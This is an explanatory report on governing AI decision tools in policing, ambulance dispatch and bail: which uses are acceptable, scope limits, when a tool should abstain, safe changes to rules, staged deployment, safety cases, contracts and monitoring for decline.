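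### A British workshop on acceptable uses

Agencies usually set these limits without consulting the people they affect. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics met for a day to consider 13 uses of AI in policing, with a focus on racial bias. Small mixed groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or unacceptable. The table shows how many groups gave each rating to six of the uses, though not every group rated every use.

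| Use | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live face recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers write that participants rejected three uses outright, but only one of them, predicting reoffending, had no support. The groups were split on the other two.

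Judging from the groups' worksheets, participants first asked whether a tool could work as claimed, then whether it would bring a real benefit and whether everyone would share in it. They also cared whether it informed an officer's judgement or replaced it. They rejected predicting reoffending at the outset because they objected to the idea itself and doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime. Some suggested asking what would help the person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. For hotspot maps, participants accepted the aim of planning patrols but objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as success.

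Groups that disagreed were often thinking about different problems. The group that rated transcription as low risk focused on data security, training and compliance with existing rules, while the group that rejected it worried that software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, especially black people. Participants were more comfortable with transcripts that wouldn't serve as evidence than with those for emergency calls or court, so a narrower scope might have brought the groups closer together. Similarly, those who accepted predicting victimisation, as VioGén does, wanted the prediction to be a "second voice" alongside other information. Others feared that it would repeat a stereotype of black women as less vulnerable.

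Participants rated live face recognition, the technology in the London trial, more favourably than its reputation would suggest, but they attached conditions. They wanted police to use it only for crimes that cause serious harm, check the watchlist for bias, and be open about where the cameras were and what results they produced. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a study it had commissioned found that, at the threshold tested, the system was more likely to correctly identify black people on the watchlist than other people on it. Participants had accepted a tool whose bias was controlled, so it would be wrong to count their ratings as support for one whose bias is not.

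The researchers say that citing their work as community support for any tool would be a misuse of it. They recruited mostly through networks connected to a police plan on race, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. All groups considered the uses in the same order, and the researchers did not test whether changing a condition changed a rating. An agency could test this by giving half the groups a version with tighter limits.

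### A scope statement for an ambulance-ranking tool

Northmoor, a hypothetical ambulance service, wants a tool like the Swedish one. Before switching it on, the service writes down what the tool may do and how to enforce each limit.

| | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted decision | Suggest which waiting patient gets the next free ambulance | The screen opens only when an ambulance is free and at least two eligible patients are waiting |
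| Eligible patients | Adults whom a nurse has assessed as needing an ambulance without lights and sirens | Software checks age, assessment and priority code, and ranks nobody who fails |
| Strength | A mark beside one patient, with reasons on request | The dispatcher must select a patient, and the software preselects none |
| Effect on others | No patient waits more than 90 minutes because of the ranking | After 90 minutes, the dispatch system moves the patient to the top regardless of score |
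| Users and data | Trained dispatchers, using data from the current call only | Personal logins and no connection to police, insurance or immigration records |
| Place and time | One dispatch centre for 12 months | The licence expires unless the medical director and an outside reviewer both renew it |

The statement also forbids using the score to refuse, cancel or downgrade an ambulance, to decide who needs lights and sirens, or to choose a patient's hospital. Managers may not use it to discipline dispatchers who disagree with it. The software hides the score once the ambulance leaves, and hospital staff never see it, so they can't mistake a low place in the queue for a medical opinion. The contract forbids the vendor from reusing the records or changing the model without written consent.

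The 90-minute rule exists because moving one patient up the ranking moves another down. Without a limit, someone with a modest score could wait all night while new patients overtook them. The rule doesn't fully solve the problem, since on a very busy night most of the queue might pass 90 minutes and the ranking would become meaningless. The service would then need more ambulances, and the shortage would at least be visible in the logs.

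If the tool fails or a patient isn't eligible, the dispatcher and nurse choose as they did before. They need to stay good at choosing without the tool, so the service turns it off for one randomly chosen shift each week. Those shifts also let the service keep comparing choices made with and without the tool.

Northmoor should widen the scope one limit at a time. If it added a second centre and children in the same month and results got worse, it couldn't tell which change had caused the decline. Each extension should start with a silent trial on the new cases, followed by a randomised comparison. Northmoor would need about 1,050 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like Sweden's, where correct choices rose from 62.5% to 68.3%. It should also require that patients ranked low don't deteriorate more often while they wait.

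Some extensions of the tool's use need more new evidence than others. At a second centre with similar patients and nurses, the main question is whether the model still ranks well. If the tool also covered patients who need lights and sirens, a mistake could cause a death rather than a longer wait, so the service would have to choose new thresholds and look for much rarer harms. Everything Northmoor had tested included a dispatcher's judgement, so even an excellent result from the original trial would not be evidence for letting the tool send ambulances by itself.

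## When should a tool give no advice?

Northmoor's scope statement excludes whole categories of patients before anyone uses the tool. A tool can also abstain on individual cases within its scope when its advice seems likely to be wrong. Abstaining prevents errors only if people handle those cases better without the advice, so an agency has to check how well people handle them on their own.

### Coverage and selective error

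Coverage is the share of cases on which a tool gives advice, and selective error is the share of that advice that is wrong. If a(x) is 1 when the tool advises on case x and 0 when it abstains, then

Coverage = P(a(x) = 1)

Selective error = P(advice is wrong | a(x) = 1)

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 calls into urgent and non-urgent.

| Tool's confidence | Calls | Tool's errors | Staff errors without the tool |
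|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 25 | 50 |
| Medium | 300 | 45 | 60 |
| Low | 200 | 80 | 60 |

If the tool advises on every call, 15% of its advice is wrong. If it abstains on low-confidence calls, it advises on 80% of calls and is wrong on about 9% of those. If it advises only when its confidence is high, it covers 50% of calls and is wrong on 5% of those.

A vendor would probably advertise the 5%, but the agency needs to know the number of errors in all 1,000 calls. If staff follow whatever advice they get, there are 150 errors at full coverage, 130 at 80% coverage and 145 at 50%. The best policy here is therefore to abstain only on the low-confidence calls. But this would lead to more errors than full coverage if staff got 90 of those calls wrong instead of 60.

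Selective error can also be misleadingly low because the tool abstains on the emergencies it is meant to detect. A tool that abstained on every cardiac arrest and correctly cleared all other calls would have a selective error of zero, but it would never help anyone in cardiac arrest. An agency should count how many of these emergencies are among the abstentions.

### Confidence cut-offs

The simplest method is to abstain when the predicted probability falls in a doubtful range. The costs of errors determine where that range lies. Let C_R be the cost of leaving a case to a person, including the person's time and the expected harm from the person's mistakes. As before, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Abstaining is the cheapest choice when both exceed C_R, which gives the rule:

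Abstain when C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, the tool should abstain when the probability of the event is between about 6% and 50%. The decision is closest at around 10%, the threshold for acting, so abstaining only near 50% would miss most of the doubtful cases. If the loss for a review is 0.9 or more, the tool should always advise. The rule also depends on good calibration, since an overconfident model will abstain too rarely.

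In MADLAD, the Swedish ambulance trial in which a tool probably improved dispatchers' choices a little, the tool marked the highest-risk patient even when its confidence was low. The mark was red if the model's confidence was above a cut-off and orange if it was below. Spangler and colleagues used pilot data to set the cut-off so that about half of situations would get each colour. After the trial, they estimated that always following the mark would have sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, so the colour carried useful information. Yet dispatchers followed the red marks 81.7% of the time and the orange ones 80.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

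Another after-the-fact estimate weakens the case for hiding the orange marks. Following the tool only when it was confident, and otherwise keeping the dispatchers' choices, would have put the sickest patient first in 71.8% of situations, compared with 72.2% for always following it. These figures imply that the tool and the dispatchers were about equally accurate in low-confidence situations, at roughly 67%.

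Hiding the orange marks might have lowered accuracy. The dispatchers' choices in that estimate seem to come from situations where the mark was on the screen, and they usually followed it. Dispatchers without the tool were right in 62.5% of all situations. If they had done equally well in low-confidence situations, hiding the orange marks would have reduced overall accuracy to about 69%. Low-confidence advice can still be better than no advice when the decision is hard for people too.

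### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and lets the agency choose how often the set should contain the true one. Suppose a tool assigns calls to one of three priorities (immediate, urgent or routine), and the agency wants the set to include the correct priority 90% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 99 past calls that the developer did not use for training and whose correct priority is known. These are the calibration cases.
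2. For each call, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct priority from 1. A high result means that the model was far off.
3. Rank the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For each new call, include every priority to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%, which is 1 − 0.75.

If the model gives a new call an 80% probability of being immediate, 15% urgent and 5% routine, the set contains only "immediate", and the tool can recommend it. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the set contains both "immediate" and "urgent". The tool can then abstain or show the dispatcher both.

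With n calibration cases and an accepted failure rate of α, step 3 takes the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If the new call resembles the calibration calls, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the model will produce larger sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases could be shuffled without changing their joint probabilities. That condition fails if the agency calibrates the tool in one city and uses it in another, or if callers start describing their symptoms differently. It also fails for a bail tool calibrated only on people whom judges released.

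The 90% is an average over all possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular tool can easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%, while 999 cases narrow the range to about 88% to 92%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit selective error. If the tool makes a single recommendation on 60 of 100 calls, all ten failures could be among those 60, so 17% of those recommendations would be wrong. An agency that plans to act only on single recommendations should measure the error rate for those recommendations separately.

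### When the average hides a failure

Suppose 5% of callers need an interpreter. If the set contains the right answer for 50% of them and for 92% of everyone else, the overall rate is still about 90%. Calibrating separately for callers who need an interpreter restores the guarantee for them as a group, but doesn't protect other groups that nobody thought to check. Separate calibration also requires enough calls from each group. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the only way to guarantee 90% is to include every answer, which makes the set useless.

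Rare events cause a similar problem. In Copenhagen, a tool could leave "cardiac arrest" out of every set and still be right for 99.3% of calls. Calibrating on known cardiac arrests alone fixes this by making the guarantee apply to them.

An unusual emergency, such as a chemical leak, is harder to prepare for because a dispatch centre might receive hundreds of calls that resemble one another but not the cases used to calibrate the tool. Copenhagen's ambulance service handles roughly 356 emergency calls a day. If the tool failed on every call for a whole day, its success rate for the year would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. An emergency manager can therefore infer little from a 90% guarantee about whether the tool will work on a particular night.

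### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off takes no account of who will handle the case instead. Learning to defer trains a model to pass on the cases that people handle better, using records of both the correct answers and the decisions people made. In its simplest form, where all errors are equally bad and passing on a case has an extra cost c, the rule is:

Defer when P(person is wrong | x) + c < P(tool is wrong | x)

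Suppose the tool has a 10% chance of error on one call and a dispatcher has a 3% chance. If c, the penalty for deferring, is 2%, the tool should defer even though its confidence is fairly high. On another call, the tool has a 30% chance of error and the dispatcher has a 40% chance, so the tool should advise. A confidence cut-off would probably have the tool advise on the first call and defer on the second.

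This approach suits decisions where people have information that the tool lacks. Allegheny County's hotline workers could hear the caller, while the score came from records, so a model might learn to defer on the kinds of call where hearing the caller matters most. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that also adapted abstention to each person's strengths.

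The drawback is that this requires a lot of data. The agency needs decisions that people made without the tool and the correct answer for each, but courts don't have the correct answers for defendants who stayed in jail. A model trained on experienced dispatchers' decisions may also defer too often once new recruits replace them. Adapting it to each dispatcher would take even more data, and few dispatchers will have handled enough cardiac arrests for anyone to estimate which kinds they miss.

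### Unfamiliar inputs

All three methods can fail on a case unlike anything in the training data, because a model may give a wrong answer with 99% confidence. The tool therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest check rejects missing, impossible or out-of-scope data, such as a call in a language that the speech software doesn't cover.

Other checks measure how far a case lies from past cases. Suppose a flood tool reads two river gauges whose levels usually rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.8. Let u and v be the number of standard deviations by which each reading differs from its average. A standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance D, is given by

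D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

If both gauges read two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1, which is high but plausible. If one reads two above and the other two below, D is about 6.3. Each reading alone is no more unusual than before, but the combination suggests a broken gauge or a blocked river, and the tool should probably give no advice.

Another method is to train several models and abstain when they disagree. But as with AI weather models, models trained on the same records may make the same mistakes. Distance measures can also miss new kinds of cases, since a new street drug might lead to calls that look like ordinary drunkenness in every field the tool records.

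These checks also raise false alarms. Suppose one call in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary calls. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct, and staff would handle about 50 extra abstentions in every 1,000 calls.

Nobody can measure how well a check detects emergencies that have never happened. A developer can get a rough estimate by, for example, removing all poisonings from the training data and testing whether the check flags them. A flood service will still need a physics-based model and an experienced forecaster for a record flood, when getting no advice from the tool would be most dangerous.

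### How people respond to abstention

Researchers usually evaluate abstention by simulation, combining a model's past answers with people's past decisions. This assumes that people who are told the tool has abstained will decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

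The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three causes, and chose treatments. They handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These were the results for the predictions that the researchers had marked for hiding:

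| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments compared with no AI was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention away from the condition the model had left out.

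This is only indirect evidence about dispatchers, because the clinicians were treating hospital patients in written cases. They all did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A tool in service wouldn't have those diagnoses, so the choices were unrealistically good.

By contrast, the earlier *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found that people classifying images were more accurate when told only that the AI had deferred (61.9%) than when told nothing about the model (58.4%). The researchers suspect that people took the message as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. In that task, the AI's prediction was either shown or hidden, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw some predictions for a patient and not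 others. If this explains the different results, withholding only some predictions is riskier than withholding all of them. A dispatch tool that warned of a stroke but abstained on cardiac arrest could lead the dispatcher to stop considering cardiac arrest.

Abstention can also change how people treat later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions. For roughly half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, everyone got sound advice to change their answer. Self-rated experts accepted that advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% of the time if it never had. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73.4% of the time if it never had, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

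The researchers attribute the experts' response to a lighter mental burden, since they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Another possible explanation is that the comparison group was told to choose a different but equally good option where the AI would have abstained, which may have irritated people who thought they knew better. Dispatchers and judges might respond like the self-rated experts, but greater acceptance would help only if the advice were good.

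An agency should at least make an abstention look different from a low score. A blank screen like Copenhagen's doesn't do this. A clear message didn't prevent missed treatments in Jabbour's study, so the agency should also compare staff decisions when the tool abstains with decisions on similar cases when the tool is switched off.

### Who handles the remaining cases

If the ordinary procedure stays fully staffed, abstentions create no more work than there was before the tool. But an agency may cut staff because it expects the tool to save time. The cases on which the tool abstains will be harder than average, so an agency that plans around the average call will have too few people to handle them.

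Suppose one nurse reviews all abstained cases and can handle ten an hour. In a standard queueing model, in which arrivals and handling times vary randomly, the average wait in hours before the nurse starts on a case is

Wait = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the number the nurse can handle. At eight cases an hour, the average wait is 24 minutes. At nine, it is 54 minutes. Abstentions will also tend to come in bursts, because a storm or a chemical leak produces both more calls and stranger ones.

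The agency should plan for extra staff rather than limit the number of abstentions. A limit would protect the nurse, but it would force the tool to advise on cases where it is likely to be wrong. The agency should also make sure that an abstention never moves a patient to the back of the queue, and it should compare abstention rates between groups. If the tool helps patients but abstains mostly on callers with strong accents, those callers will miss the benefit.

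### Keeping the existing rule when the data can't support a change

Changing the rule a tool uses calls for similar caution. Many risk scores follow fixed rules, so everyone with the same recorded facts gets the same recommendation. The records therefore contain no direct evidence of what would have happened to those people under a different recommendation. Safe policy learning changes the rule only where the data, together with stated assumptions, show that the results would be no worse.

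Suppose a score flags people with four or more points as likely to commit a violent crime, and six of every 100 people with exactly four points go on to commit one. An agency is considering whether to stop flagging people with four points. It can't tell from its records how many of them would offend without the flag, but if it assumes a limit on how much the flag's effect differs between neighbouring scores, it might be able to narrow the number to between four and nine. In the worst case, dropping the flag leads to three more violent crimes. It also means 100 fewer flags, so the change is safe as long as a violent crime is less than 33 times as bad as a flag. If the assumption allowed for as many as 26 violent crimes, a violent crime would have to be less than five times as bad as a flag.

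The general method calculates this worst case for every candidate rule and picks the one with the best result:

Choose the rule that maximises the minimum of (value of new rule − value of existing rule)

The minimum covers every possibility consistent with the data and the assumptions. Keeping the existing rule always gives a difference of zero, so the method never chooses a rule whose worst-case difference is negative.

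*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, using the 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County bail trial. The assessment flags a defendant as a violence risk at four points or more, and a flag automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail with maximum supervision. Under one set of assumptions, the threshold could safely rise to six points, flagging fewer people. Giving the judge the assessment had led to more cash bail for people with five points, without a matching fall in violent crime. The method kept the existing threshold when a violent crime was counted as at least 13 times as bad as a flag.

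Ben-Michael and colleagues found no good support for changing the scores for missed court dates and new crimes, or the bail recommendation. Each score has six levels, which left too little evidence about what a different level would do. For the bail recommendation, the part of the range they could study included only three cases in which the tool recommended cash bail for a defendant with a new-crime score of 3. They stress that a lack of evidence for changing a rule doesn't make the rule a good one.

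"Safe" also has a limited meaning here. The researchers used an 80% confidence level, which allows up to about a one in five chance that the new rule is worse, even if the assumptions are correct. They counted the burden of a flag but not of the judge's decision that followed. When they included the judge's decisions, the results were too uncertain to justify any change. The method also compares average results across all defendants, so a change that is safe overall could still be worse for a particular group.

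A court could get better evidence by randomly withholding the flag for some defendants with four or five points. It would first have to decide whether that was ethical, since a mistake could leave someone in jail needlessly or expose a member of the public to violence.

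## How should a tool enter service, and when should it be withdrawn?

An agency without an AI tool should keep its existing procedure until evidence supports a change. It gathers that evidence in stages, which are worthwhile only if the agency is willing to stop at any of them.

Two frameworks set out stages for bringing a tool into service. The Council on Criminal Justice published one for US agencies in March 2026, with five phases: readiness, classification, procurement, implementation and ongoing management. The College of Policing guides forces in England and Wales from a first idea to live use. The table combines the two into eight stages, with some stopping points stricter than either framework's.

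| Stage | Evidence it produces | Who decides | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | A measured problem and a target | Agency head | Nobody can say what should improve |
| Comparison with other remedies | Cost and likely benefit of each | Agency head | A simpler remedy does as well |
| Retrospective test | Errors and calibration on the agency's own records | Project lead, with data protection and security officers | The tool misses criteria set beforehand |
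| Silent trial | The same measures on live cases, plus downtime | The same group | Results fall well short of the retrospective test |
| Limited pilot | Decisions and harms with and without the tool | Senior operational leader | Decisions don't improve |
| Decision to proceed | All results, with outside advice | Chief constable or agency head | A safeguard is missing |
| Monitoring | Errors, complaints and changes in the data | A named senior officer | A preset alarm goes off |
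| Withdrawal | A record of the fault and whom it affected | The same officer | The fallback isn't ready, unless carrying on is worse |

### Is a tool the best remedy?

The Council on Criminal Justice advises an agency to pause if it can't say clearly what problem it has or why AI would solve it better than something else. Northmoor, the hypothetical ambulance service, could state its problem as "the sickest waiting patient gets the next ambulance only 62% of the time", which also gives it a way to measure success. "Our dispatchers are under pressure" would be much less useful, because no test could show that the problem had been solved.

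The framework compares a tool with the best alternative use of the same money. Suppose the tool costs Northmoor £120,000 a year and improves 5.8% of 3,000 choices, the same gain as in the Swedish trial. That makes 174 better choices at about £690 each. If a nurse on £60,000 a year could phone waiting patients again and improve 120 choices, each better choice would cost £500, and Northmoor should hire the nurse first.

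The College of Policing's *Embed*, part of its official professional practice, requires evidence that a tool works better than existing approaches "and/or" gives the police a new capability. The "or" is a loophole because it allows a new capability to qualify without evidence that it works better. No officer can compare every face in a crowd with a watchlist, so live face recognition counts as a new capability even if ordinary detective work would find as many wanted people for the same money.

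### The risk-and-opportunity matrix

In the second phase of the Council on Criminal Justice's process, a team of operational, legal and front-line staff rates a tool's risk and potential benefit.

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Proceed carefully, with every safeguard and the agency head's written approval | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Proceed with basic safeguards | Do a cost-benefit analysis first |

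"Substantial" risk starts at only about 4 on a scale of 10. A tool probably qualifies if it influences an arrest or bail decision, or even just processes sensitive personal data. Almost every tool discussed so far would therefore be in the top row. For these tools, the team should also include community representatives.

The opportunity rating therefore decides most cases, but it is the weaker half of the matrix. The team rates opportunity before the agency has run a pilot, so it has to rely on research from elsewhere or on the vendor's claims. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software, for example, could reasonably have earned a high rating before its disappointing trial. An agency should redo the rating once it has pilot results.

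### Tests before anyone relies on the tool

The College of Policing's *Evolve* (2025) requires a test on the force's own data and lists reasons to close or rethink a project, including poor data, a lack of expertise and benefits too small to justify the cost. StopWatch, a British group that campaigns on stop and search, criticised the College's draft guidance for admitting that police data may be unrepresentative without offering a remedy. The criticism is fair, and a force should also look for evidence outside its own records, such as victim surveys.

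The retrospective test should also check the installed software, because programmers may have copied the formula wrongly even if a good study supports the model. Someone can calculate the correct scores for a few dozen invented cases by hand and compare them with the software's scores.

The College of Policing's next step is a "beta" test, in which a few officers try the locked tool on live data without any effect on the public. Avoiding any effect is hard, because an officer who has seen a high score can't forget it when deciding what to do. The force could have officers record their decision before they see the score, or show the scores only to colleagues who aren't handling the case. Either way, the test reveals practical faults, such as the downtime that made Copenhagen's software miss a quarter of its calls, but it can't show whether the tool improves decisions.

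### Field-testing a tool

That takes a pilot in which the tool can affect real decisions. NAIAC, a committee that advised the US president on AI, ranked six designs for testing police tools in its *Findings and Recommendation* (2024). The weakest compares a case that used the tool with a similar one that didn't. The second compares the periods before and after the tool arrived, and the third adds a comparison area that never got it. The fourth introduces the tool in different districts at different times. Randomised trials rank higher, and the best are blind, so officers don't know whether a recommendation came from the tool. The Los Angeles patrol trial came close to this, because officers couldn't tell the software's maps from the analysts'.

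The committee's example shows why the ranking matters. In Miami, violent crimes that detectives investigated with help from the police's Real Time Crime Center had 66% better odds of being solved than similar cases without it. That is a smaller gain than it sounds, because 66% better odds would raise a 40% solve rate to about 53%. The comparison also wasn't randomised, so although researchers adjusted for the type of crime and the neighbourhood, the centre may have helped most with cases that already had good video.

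NAIAC made three recommendations:

- Federal police agencies should follow a standard approach to field tests, with a stated baseline and a stated method. An agency could skip the test if another had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in substantially similar conditions.
- Agencies should publish their plans and results, even if they decide not to adopt the tool.
- The government should pay for trials in state and local forces.

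The second recommendation would do the most good. The results of the Australian trial of software for cardiac-arrest calls seem never to have been published, and other dispatch centres can't learn from failures that go unreported. The waiver in the first recommendation would save money, but "substantially similar" is a loose test when a tool can work in one county and fail in another.

The proposals seem to have had little effect. The first two depended on the White House amending a 2024 memo to federal agencies, and a new administration replaced that memo in April 2025. The replacement still requires agencies to test high-impact uses before deployment. But there appears to be no national programme of police field trials like the one NAIAC proposed.

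### Who can say no

Both frameworks have agencies set success criteria before a pilot, but they differ on what happens when a pilot shows neither harm nor benefit, as in Copenhagen. The Council on Criminal Justice's final checkpoint blocks a tool that violates constitutional rights or does harm that nobody can fix, and allows a "successful" one, but has no rule for an inconclusive result. The College of Policing's stricter rule requires further development and another trial before wider use if a tool misses its success criteria. This rule is better because without it, the easiest way to get a tool approved would be to run a small, weak pilot.

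In England and Wales, a police force's chief constable and head of information security must both approve a tool's deployment. A senior leader must also record why the tool is necessary, not just desirable, and why less intrusive means wouldn't work. The project lead makes most of the decisions before that point, even though someone who has spent a year on a project is poorly placed to decide whether to end it.

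The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) recommends an ethics committee to provide independent judgement on high-risk tools, with an independent chair and members from universities, policing and local communities. The office of the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, should convene it. A less formal group is enough for lower-risk tools.

The committee can demand evidence, delay a project and put its objections on record. The force should document the advice and how it affected the decision, and publish this where appropriate. But the committee can't stop a deployment, because it only advises and the chief constable decides. It also relies on what the force tells it, so it is unlikely to find a programming error.

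The community committees that the Council on Criminal Justice recommends also cannot refuse a tool, only raise concerns and recommend changes. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for public agencies, allows for a stronger check by giving final authority over some high-risk uses to a body that can refuse them, such as the city council. A police force could adopt a weaker version of this check by requiring its chief to publish reasons for rejecting the committee's advice before the tool goes live.

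### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long used them. Neither framework calls for one, although the reports and assessments they require would supply much of the evidence. A safety case ties each piece of evidence to a claim, which makes gaps in the evidence easier to see.

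Northmoor's main claim might be that ranking patients with its tool puts nobody at more risk than the ordinary procedure does. That claim depends on several others:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The installed software gives the same scores as the tested model | Invented cases with known answers | A single wrong score |
| Dispatchers choose better with the tool | Randomised comparison | A result compatible with serious harm |
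| Low-ranked patients are safe while they wait | Records of patients who deteriorate in the queue | More deterioration than on shifts without the tool |
| Staff can manage without the tool | One randomly chosen shift a week without it | Worsening choices on those shifts |
| Northmoor would notice if the tool got worse | Monitoring plan | Too few events to reveal a decline |

People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. Northmoor should therefore pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument, and let that person add rows to the table.

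### Contracts and audits

The agency can check these claims only if its contract gives it the data. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends that the agency keep ownership of its data and forbid the vendor to train models on them without written consent. The agency should also have the right to audit how the vendor handles the data. The contract should require the vendor to store every score, including those that raised no alert, because otherwise nobody can count the cases the tool missed.

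The recommended contract lets the agency terminate for convenience, for poor performance or because of concerns about rights. It also makes the vendor liable for the system's errors and requires it to compensate the agency for civil rights violations the system causes. A small police department may struggle to get such terms from a large company. In that case, the Council on Criminal Justice advises looking for another vendor or reconsidering the use of AI. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow if only one company sells what the agency wants.

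The framework puts the contract before the pilot, so an agency may pay for a tool before learning that it doesn't help. The agency can protect itself by writing the pilot's success criteria into the contract and making most of the payment depend on the tool meeting them.

An independent audit is limited by what the auditor can access. Eticas had to audit VioGén without seeing its data, but the Dutch justice inspectorate read the program code and version history of the probation tool OxRec and found errors that no interview would have revealed. Contracts should give auditors that kind of access. Ideally, the agency also shouldn't choose its own auditor, for the same reason that a project lead shouldn't decide whether to end the project.

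### What monitoring can detect

After a tool goes live, the agency has to find out whether it is getting worse. Copenhagen's software processed about 69 calls a month that concerned a cardiac arrest, and it detected 85% of them. Even if nothing about the software changes, chance will move the monthly figure. Its standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 69) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

Two standard errors either way gives a range from about 76% to 94%. Suppose the ambulance service investigates whenever a month falls below 76%. That will happen by chance about once every three and a half years, which is tolerable. But if the true sensitivity drops to 80%, a month has only about a one in five chance of setting off the alarm. Combining months makes the check more sensitive but slower:

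| Period | Cardiac arrests | Investigate below | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 69 | 76% | 21% |
| 3 months | 207 | 80% | 50% |
| 12 months | 828 | 82.5% | 96% |

If the service keeps a running total, it doesn't have to choose a period. Each month, it adds the number of arrests the software missed, subtracts 12, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. At 85% sensitivity, the software misses about 10 a month, so the total stays near zero. At 80%, it misses about 14, and the total climbs to ten in roughly six months, a level it would seldom reach by chance. But by then the software will have missed about 20 more arrests than it would have at 85%.

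Some warning signs appear sooner because they don't depend on knowing the outcome. The software raised about 330 alerts a month, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 11%, so a 20% change would stand out at once. It wouldn't prove that accuracy had fallen, since a flu epidemic might also change the calls, but it would be a reason to investigate. Missing data, downtime and the abstention rate are also worth tracking because they can be measured before outcomes are known.

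The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a full reassessment of substantial-risk tools every year. At a dispatch centre with 10,000 calls a year, an annual review may not have enough data to detect that a tool has got worse. At Copenhagen's base rate, the centre would see about 66 cardiac arrests a year, so its annual figure for missed arrests would be as noisy as Copenhagen's monthly one. The tool could pass several annual reviews in a row while missing a third more arrests than it used to.

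Reports from staff and the public can reveal faults that statistics miss. For example, a dispatcher may notice that the tool always ranks diabetic patients last. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends issue logs and protection for whistleblowers, and the College of Policing requires a complaints procedure. These measures keep reports mostly within the agency or its overseers. Aviation has a better arrangement, in which pilots report near misses confidentially and other airlines learn from them. A shared register for dispatch or police tools should include near misses and outages as well as cases of harm.

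### Updates and retraining

When monitoring shows a decline in performance, an agency can retrain the model on recent cases, but the old test results don't automatically apply to the retrained model. The Swedish ambulance tool needed retraining during its trial, so an agency should expect to retrain its own tool and plan how to approve the new version.

The College of Policing requires forces to review and reverify a tool after any upgrade. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a contract that requires the vendor to announce every change and lets the agency refuse updates that alter the risk. The right to refuse is useless if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and switches off the old version. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* therefore recommends including procedures for rolling back an update in the contract.

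The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) calls for a completely new assessment if an update changes how a tool learns or decides, if the agency uses the tool on new people or for a new purpose, or if errors, rights concerns or new laws emerge. An AI feature added to an existing product counts as a new tool. The appendix has vendors return to conduct this assessment, but the framework elsewhere requires independent validation for substantial-risk tools, so the agency should assign the work to someone other than the vendor.

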